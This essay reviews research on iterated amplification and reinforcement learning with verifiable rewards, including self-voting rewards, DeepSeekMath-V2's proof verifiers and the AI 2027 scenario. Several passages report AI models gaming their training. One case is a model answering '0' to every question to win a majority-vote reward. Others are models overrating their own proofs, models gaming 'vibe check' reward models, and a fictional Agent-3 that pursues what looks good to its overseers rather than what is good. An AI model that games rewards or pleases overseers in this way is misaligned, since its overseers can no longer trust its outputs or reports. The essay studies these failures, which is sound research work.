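Zuo and colleagues suggest that a reward derived from the model's own votes makes reward hacking less likely. Later experiments contradict this. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on science questions with voting rewards learned to answer "0" to everything. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, it worked out the right amount, 68.4 grams, and then gave 0 as its final answer. All the other samples had the same final answer, so this one got full reward.

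This failure occurs because the loop rewards agreement. A vote cannot improve on a model that gives the same answer every time, so any such model is a fixed point, whether its answer is right or wrong. HCH is also a fixed point, but it depends on how a person judges questions, while a voting loop can settle on anything the copies agree on. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a version of this for a single prompt, showing that rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's initially most likely answer toward 1, even if that answer is wrong.

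*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that the loop will help as long as votes are more accurate than single answers in every round. That condition can fail partway through training. In the experiments in *Co-rewarding* (2025), accuracy under voting rewards peaked early and then fell sharply, especially on harder questions. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports that small datasets can prevent this collapse. Developers could also stop training at the peak, but to recognize it they would have to measure real accuracy, which requires an answer key even if the model never trains on it.

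Drawing more samples cannot fix a majority vote when the model's most common answer is wrong. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish this error from chance error, which decreases as the number of samples grows. They say that the first kind generally cannot be detected without outside supervision, so their method only limits the damage from chance. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong and also marks some answers as ones to avoid. This should reduce the harm from weak majorities, but a wrong answer with strong agreement would still be rewarded.

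Amplification could avoid this problem if H asks questions that expose the mistake, a step that voting loops lack. For example, a person who doubted the answer "0" could ask whether a solution containing no sucrose meets the request.

### Answers that nobody can check

Voting works when answers match exactly, as numbers and multiple-choice letters do, but sixty-four essays on which transit system to build will all differ. *Semantic Voting* (2025) proposes voting based on meaning instead of exact matches, for open-ended tasks that no program can check. Other researchers reward a model for being confident in its answer or let it judge its own responses.

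None of these rewards needs an answer key, but each has a weakness. Voting by meaning favors whatever the model already tends to recommend. If the model recommends the cheaper design in most of the 64 essays because it gives too little weight to service, training will strengthen that tendency. Confidence rewards have a similar problem, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Self-judgment has the weaknesses of other learned judges, and the judge may also overlook the same things the writer did.

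A reward based on the model's own opinions can make the model more consistent, which helps when its typical judgment is sound. But the model can't learn from this reward how much a city should be willing to pay for shorter waiting times. In amplification, that information comes from H.

### Proofs that the model checks itself

DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1-Zero's training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company later trained a model to write and check proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Training started with 17,503 competition problems and no reference solutions.

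1. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. A model, the verifier here, learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score.
2. The verifier could get the score right while inventing faults, so mathematicians also scored its critiques. A "meta-verifier" learned from them to judge whether the reported faults were real.
3. A proof generator trained on the verifier's scores. It also had to assess its own proof, and earned more if the assessment was accurate.
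4. As the generator's proofs became harder to judge, the system ran many verifications of each one and used meta-verification to confirm any faults. The verifier then trained on the resulting labels.

Item 4 amplifies the overseer. Many slow checks together find faults that a single check would often miss, and the verifier then learns to reach the same judgment in one pass. If one check notices a subtle fault 5% of the time, 64 checks notice it at least once about 96% of the time. Meta-verification makes this practical, because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. Automatic labels completely replaced human ones in the last two rounds, and Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

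The reward also discourages the generator from overrating its own proofs. It gives a weight of 0.76 to the proof and 0.24 to the self-assessment. A worthless proof earns nothing if the generator rates it perfect, but 0.24 if the generator accurately describes what is wrong with it. Before this training, the generator tended to label its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes.

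With a great deal of computation per problem, the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human contestant scored 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, not the model itself.

The training used human judgment, in the form of scoring rules and experts' scores, but no answer key. DeepSeekMath-V2 is therefore probably the best evidence so far that an overseer can improve along with the model it supervises. As in the 2018 design, people judge a limited sample, models learn to imitate the judgments, and extra computation extends those judgments to harder cases. The training also goes beyond a single round, since each new verifier starts from a model that combines the skills of the previous verifier and generator.

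This result may not extend to all of amplification, for two reasons. First, if the verifier cannot detect some kind of mistake, running it 64 times won't help, and the generator may share the weakness because it starts each round as a copy of the verifier. Second, proofs are unusually suited to this method because experts mostly agree on what makes a proof valid and can point to a gap in one. Two competent planners could agree on every fact about the transit designs and still score the recommendation differently.

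### A teacher that has seen the answer

By 2026, several groups were using on-policy self-distillation, which at first looks even more like amplification. One model serves as both teacher and student, but the teacher has additional information in its prompt. The student answers a question, and the teacher assigns probabilities to the possible next words at each point in the answer. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, so the student gets feedback on every word.

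The extra information usually includes an answer key. In *DASH* (Hou, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is given a full reference solution, including the final answer, for each of 29,434 mathematics problems. This method therefore relies more on an answer key than RLVR, which uses only the final answer. The teacher is better than the student because it has more information, not because it does more computation.

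*Teach Me After You Learn It* (Zhai and Chen, 2026) cites other groups' findings that the plain version of the method can change a model's style, make it leak the privileged information, and weaken it on unfamiliar subjects. Zhai and Chen's version keeps a verifier's reward and uses the teacher only to adjust how strongly each word counts in training.

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves the result most relevant to amplification, which is that a small step toward a better teacher can make the student worse. Suppose three possible answers are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The student gives them 10%, 60% and 30% of the time, averaging 0.40. The teacher gives them 50%, 1% and 49% of the time, averaging about 0.51.

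A common training objective penalizes the student most for the middle answer, which the teacher almost never gives. In an idealized first step, about a third of the probability taken from that answer goes to the best answer and two thirds to the worst. The student's average falls, although it would rise if the student copied the teacher completely. Christiano and colleagues asked only that the group do better than a single copy of X. Agrawal and colleagues show that this isn't always enough, because the result also depends on how distillation is done.

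They propose a different objective that avoids the problem under standard assumptions. It needs only examples of the teacher's answers, so the teacher could be a human expert, or in principle a human working with copies of the model. But their experiments used correct answers, reference solutions and records of programs running, so they did not test distillation without an outside check.

In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) train the amplification step itself. A 4-billion-parameter model reasons, summarizes its progress, discards the reasoning and continues from the summary. Repeating this raised its score on one mathematics contest from 40% with 16,000 tokens to nearly 70% with about half a million. The method resembles Christiano's idea of repeatedly updating a workspace, and shows that models can learn to make better use of their own earlier work. However, training checked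 final answers against an answer key, and the model still needs all the extra computation when it answers.

### Deep Cogito's claim

Deep Cogito, an American startup, says it trains its models by iterated distillation and amplification. It made the claim in April 2025, when it released open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, built on Llama and Qwen models. According to the company, the amplification step uses extra computation to reach better results, and the distillation step trains the model to internalize them. In July 2025, it said its newer models' reasoning chains were about 60% shorter than R1's because the models had learned a better sense of where their reasoning should go.

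If that is right, Deep Cogito has trained models to think faster, which RLVR does not directly aim to do. But the company has not publicly described the amplification step in enough detail to show whether a person directs it or whether an answer key decides which results the model learns from. Its description of the method fits the broad definition in *AI 2027* better than the 2018 proposal. The models' benchmark scores are evidence that the company can train good models, but weak evidence about which part of its method made them good.

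### Capability and alignment

Almost all these experiments test capability. Zuo and colleagues measured how many contest problems a model solved, and most of the work on self-distillation used the same measure.

Two experiments come somewhat closer to testing alignment. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the generator usually identified the real faults in the proofs it failed to complete, which is a narrow kind of honesty. But training rewarded that honesty directly, so the result does not show that the model would admit mistakes elsewhere. In the book experiment, the model was trained to produce what people wanted from a summary, and better-informed readers checked the result. That is close to asking whether H would endorse the group's answer on reflection. But the experiment measured only summary quality, and a model that summarizes novels has little opportunity to pursue another aim.

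A real test would run several rounds of amplification and distillation on questions like the transit comparison. After each round, people who had studied the question at length would judge the recommendations, and researchers would measure behavior that training never rewarded, as MacDiarmid and colleagues did after teaching a model to cheat. None of the experiments without an answer key ran such a test.

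## Whether AI companies' choice of verifiable rewards counts against amplification

AI companies have done far more work on RLVR than anyone has published on amplification without an answer key. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI alignment, asked on the LessWrong forum whether the companies' choice of RLVR is evidence about amplification. He invited correction, but his question contains an argument.

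1. Language models have learned from nearly everything people have written.
2. If such models reasoned well enough, iterated amplification could raise them to any level of ability, and companies would use it.
3. Companies instead raise ability mainly through RLVR.
4. So the models probably do not reason well enough.

Dai leaves the second premise unstated and offers three possible explanations for the conclusion. The problem may be with language models, either their design or how companies train them. It may be with human reasoning, in which case HCH would never have worked. Or it may be with reasoning itself, if no reasoner can reach arbitrary levels of ability just by repeating the process. A problem with language models would only delay amplification until better models arrive, while either of the others would limit it permanently.

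The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because it concerns "arbitrary" levels of ability. Christiano needed a loop that keeps up with the best alternatives, and one that stalled far above the level of today's models might do that.

### Evidence, speed and an unspecified procedure

One reply agreed that language models have a deficiency that developers can fix, but argued that HCH would also hit a limit, because thinking cannot replace evidence. More thought can only draw out what a reasoner's data already imply. A huge tree of people could study old census tables for years and still not know how many residents would ride a new tram line. The reply added that getting more evidence often takes far less computation than working out the answer. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless, and more thought cannot prevent this.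 If an error doubles every day, measurements ten times as precise extend the forecast by only a little over three days.

This is a good argument that reasoning alone has limits, but it doesn't explain the choice Dai asked about. Companies have used RLVR most visibly in mathematics, where the statement of a problem usually contains everything needed to solve it. A model that fails a competition problem doesn't lack evidence about the world. Comparing its attempts with the answer key shows which were wrong. Evidence is scarcer for the transit question, but H could order a survey.

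According to the same reply, much of RLVR's gain comes from working something out slowly and then training the model to do it faster. If so, companies have adopted part of amplification rather than rejecting it. Training does reduce the number of attempts a model needs, but there is less evidence that it shortens the model's thinking. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem, and the May 2025 release used about 23,000, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

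That increase gives Dai's argument some support. A company pays for those tokens every time someone uses the model, so it has a strong reason to distill long reasoning into short reasoning if it can without losing accuracy. Longer chains suggest that this is difficult, or that companies would rather put the effort into better answers.

Another participant in the discussion accepted the point about speed but added that when there are very many things to try, a model needs good instincts about which are promising before practice can make it faster. The internet has enough checkable mathematics and code to teach such instincts up to the human range and somewhat beyond. On this view, the method should work less well in subjects where checkable examples are rare.

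Another commenter asked what the amplification procedure was supposed to be. As he understood it, training on successful outputs makes similar outputs more likely, and RLVR probably does much the same, so he couldn't tell how different the results would be. The question is reasonable because the candidate procedures fail in different ways. A voting loop stops improving once the copies agree, even on a wrong answer. A tree of separate workers loses whatever they can't put into words. The commenter raised this second problem against HCH, noting that a person who thinks about a question for longer keeps intuitions about it, while a chain of separate thinkers passes on only text. That would be a fault in how HCH organizes reasoning, which is not among Dai's three explanations.

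He also gave figures that cast doubt on the first premise. By one estimate, the web contains at most about 160 trillion tokens of high-quality text. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, only about a tenth of that maximum, although the text it left out may be less useful.

### Whether companies rely mainly on RLVR

In slides presenting their pass@k results, Yue and colleagues call RLVR the key to the success of reasoning models. That supports the third premise, but the method that turned language models into reasoning models need not be the main source of their ability. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers still train these models heavily on human preferences.

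The LessWrong post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* disputes the premise. A commenter gives an intuition for why: a model that learns by imitation gets information from every token, while reinforcement learning needs orders of magnitude more tokens to teach it something new. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, however long the response. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, each verdict carries about 0.47 bits on average, spread over perhaps 12,000 tokens. The commenter tentatively suggests that imitation supplies the reasoning strategies, and RLVR mostly improves how well the model chooses when to use each one.

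Counting bits can mislead, because one bit about whether an answer is right may be worth more than thousands of bits about how people phrase things. The balance may also have shifted. Another forum writer thought RLVR had little influence on the leading models of 2025 but expected it to have much more in 2026 and 2027.

The researcher Beren Millidge, quoted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, wrote that companies also pay billions of dollars to people with doctorates, physicians and other experts. The experts write questions with example answers and reasoning, which the models learn to imitate. Millidge compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which programmers wrote experts' knowledge directly into code.

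This spending may be better evidence for Dai's conclusion than RLVR is. If a group of model copies could produce reasoning as good as an expert's, companies could save much of that money. But the spending also weakens the idea that companies avoid amplification because people are too expensive, since they can evidently afford to employ someone in the role of H. However, H would have to keep judging new work as the model changed, whereas an expert's worked example can be reused.

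OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was not counting on reinforcement learning alone either. He suggested that reasoning combined with "a much bigger model" might produce the first signs of new scientific knowledge, according to The Decoder's report on Yue's results.

### Other reasons to prefer a verifier

The unstated second premise is the weakest, because companies had good reasons to choose RLVR whether or not amplification works. One reason is that checks are easy to run and hard to dispute. In August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy wrote that nobody had convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. In the same passage, which Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, he called the reward model trained on people's ratings a "vibe check" that the language model soon learns to game, and asked how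 anyone would give an objective reward for summarizing an article. RLVR avoided this problem by starting with tasks that have an objective reward.

Researchers' habits matter too. In his slides *Rethinking LLM Reasoning*, Xiang Yue (not the Yue of the pass@k study) lists reasons why the field keeps working on mathematics. The problems are clearly defined and easy to verify, computer scientists understand them well, and progress on them might carry over to reasoning in general. He presents the last reason as a hope that still needs testing.

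There is also a market for verifiable skills. Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments, for example to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He draws a conclusion close to Dai's. If models were about to learn as people do, he argues, there would be little point in training them on one verifiable skill after another. His argument for a fault in language models is more specific, because it rests on how much help they need with each new skill. But the fault he describes is an inability to learn on the job, and a model with that fault could still benefit from H splitting up a question.

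RLVR was also simple. *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* summed up the R1 recipe as "guess & check". A company that can improve its models this way has little reason to build an overseer from people and copies of a model. Ought thought that dividing up reasoning could work, but it predicted in 2022 that developers would drift toward training on outcomes anyway.

Finally, nobody has published a test of amplification at a scale comparable to R1-Zero's training. The 2018 experiments used toy problems, and the book-summary project left out distillation. Companies may have tried more privately, but they seldom publish failures, so outsiders can't count unreported ones as evidence.

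Companies' choice of RLVR is only weak evidence that amplification soon stalls. Suppose there is a 95% chance that they would choose RLVR if amplification soon stalls, and an 80% chance if it doesn't. Someone who had thought the two outcomes equally likely should then raise the probability of stalling from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%. These figures are invented, but companies have so many other reasons to choose RLVR that the chance of their choosing it if amplification doesn't soon stall can't be very low.

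Dai has also argued that AI abilities are skewed even more than human abilities toward short, easily checked tasks, and that models are worse than people at philosophy. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* reports this view and suggests RLVR as an obvious possible cause. A model could be bad at philosophy because it cannot reason well about it, or because companies rarely trained it to. If training is the cause, companies' choice of RLVR may make amplification harder to try later, because H's copies of the model would be weak on the open-ended subquestions that most need good answers.

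### The opposite reading in AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* treats amplification as one of two breakthroughs that drive AI progress in March 2027. A fictional company, OpenBrain, has its model Agent-3 think for longer, use tools and consult other AIs. This produces records of research attempts, labelled by whether they succeeded. OpenBrain then uses reinforcement learning to train the model to reach the same conclusions in fewer steps. It soon runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up 30 times.

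Dai thinks companies use RLVR in place of amplification, while the scenario counts training on mathematics and code with clear answers as an early version of amplification. Much of the disagreement is about how to define amplification. The rest is about whether the loop keeps working when there are no clear answers to check against. In the scenario it does, because models become good enough at judging subjective things such as the quality of a piece of work.

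The scenario cites the 2018 amplification paper as evidence that self-improvement "for general intelligence" had seen minor successes before. A critic on LessWrong objected that the paper covers five narrow algorithmic tasks and contains no claims about wider ones. A defender answered that the sentence only describes the past and was never meant to justify the scenario's later claim about subjective work.

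The defender is right about how the passage is built, but results on five toy problems don't demonstrate general intelligence. The critic also said that Google's majority-vote experiment doesn't support the later claim it is cited for, which seems correct because those votes needed answers that match exactly. DeepSeek's later work on proofs is better evidence that models can learn to judge work without a stored answer, though only in a field where experts mostly agree.

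Even in the scenario, amplification does not achieve what Christiano wanted. Agent-3 ends up trying to do what looks good to OpenBrain rather than what is good. OpenBrain also struggles to train good judgment about which research to pursue, because feedback is slow and data are scarce, as they are in transit planning. The scenario is therefore optimistic about amplification as a way to make a model more capable, but not as a way to align it or to train it on tasks whose results take years to arrive.

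### What a safe distillation step would cost

Companies might also pass over amplification because a safe version would be too slow to develop. Dai and Ofer discussed this in 2019 in the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, where Ofer doubted that a distillation step restricted enough to trust could compete with training without that restriction. Christiano had been more hopeful in 2017, when he thought the chance was "perhaps as high as 50%" that his basic strategy could eventually train harmless, state-of-the-art agents.

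When Dai asked for an estimate, Ofer imagined OpenAI building artificial general intelligence (AGI) as fast as it could on $10 million a year, while the rest of the world stood still. He then estimated how much longer it would take to build an equally capable aligned system by iterated amplification.

| Time needed, compared with the unrestricted system | Ofer's probability that the aligned system would be ready by then |
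|---|---|
| The same | 0.1% |
| 1.1 times | 3% |
| 1.2 times | 3% |
| 1.5 times | 4% |
| 2 times | 5% |
| 5 times | 10% |
| 10 times | 30% |
| 100 times | 60% |

Ofer estimated that if the unrestricted system took five years, the aligned one would have a 5% chance of being ready within ten years and a 40% chance of not being ready within 500 years. His estimates cover only a narrow version of amplification, in which distillation consists of supervised learning plus whatever makes it safe. He said he knew of no strong evidence either way, and concluded that amplification would probably need help from government policy.

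Dai similarly thought that someone who optimizes only for efficiency will probably get more of it than someone who also has to ensure safety. He also warned that slow progress on a safety method would be hard to interpret, because building safe and competitive AI might be too hard, the method might be wrong, the researchers might not be good enough, or they might have started too early. The same warning applies to his later argument based on companies' use of RLVR.

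Researchers cannot use RLVR to test the numbers in the table, because nobody has built either of the systems being compared and training by reinforcement learning falls outside Ofer's narrow definition. His underlying prediction, that restricting how a model learns makes it much less capable, is easier to test. Researchers could train one copy of a base model with ordinary RLVR and another by distillation under a proposed safety restriction, then compare how much computing each needs to reach the same score on new mathematics problems.

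There is little evidence so far of how much restrictions reduce a model's performance. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered coding performance, which suggests that some restrictions have only a small effect. But that reward only made the reasoning easier to read, and nobody would trust a model because of it. Ofer had in mind restrictions strong enough to rule out dangerous behavior, and no one has yet measured how much one of those lowers a reasoning model's performance.

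Such a test would also favor RLVR, because it would use problems with answer keys. On the transit question, the unrestricted model might be ready sooner but give worse advice, so comparing development times means little there unless someone can judge the advice.
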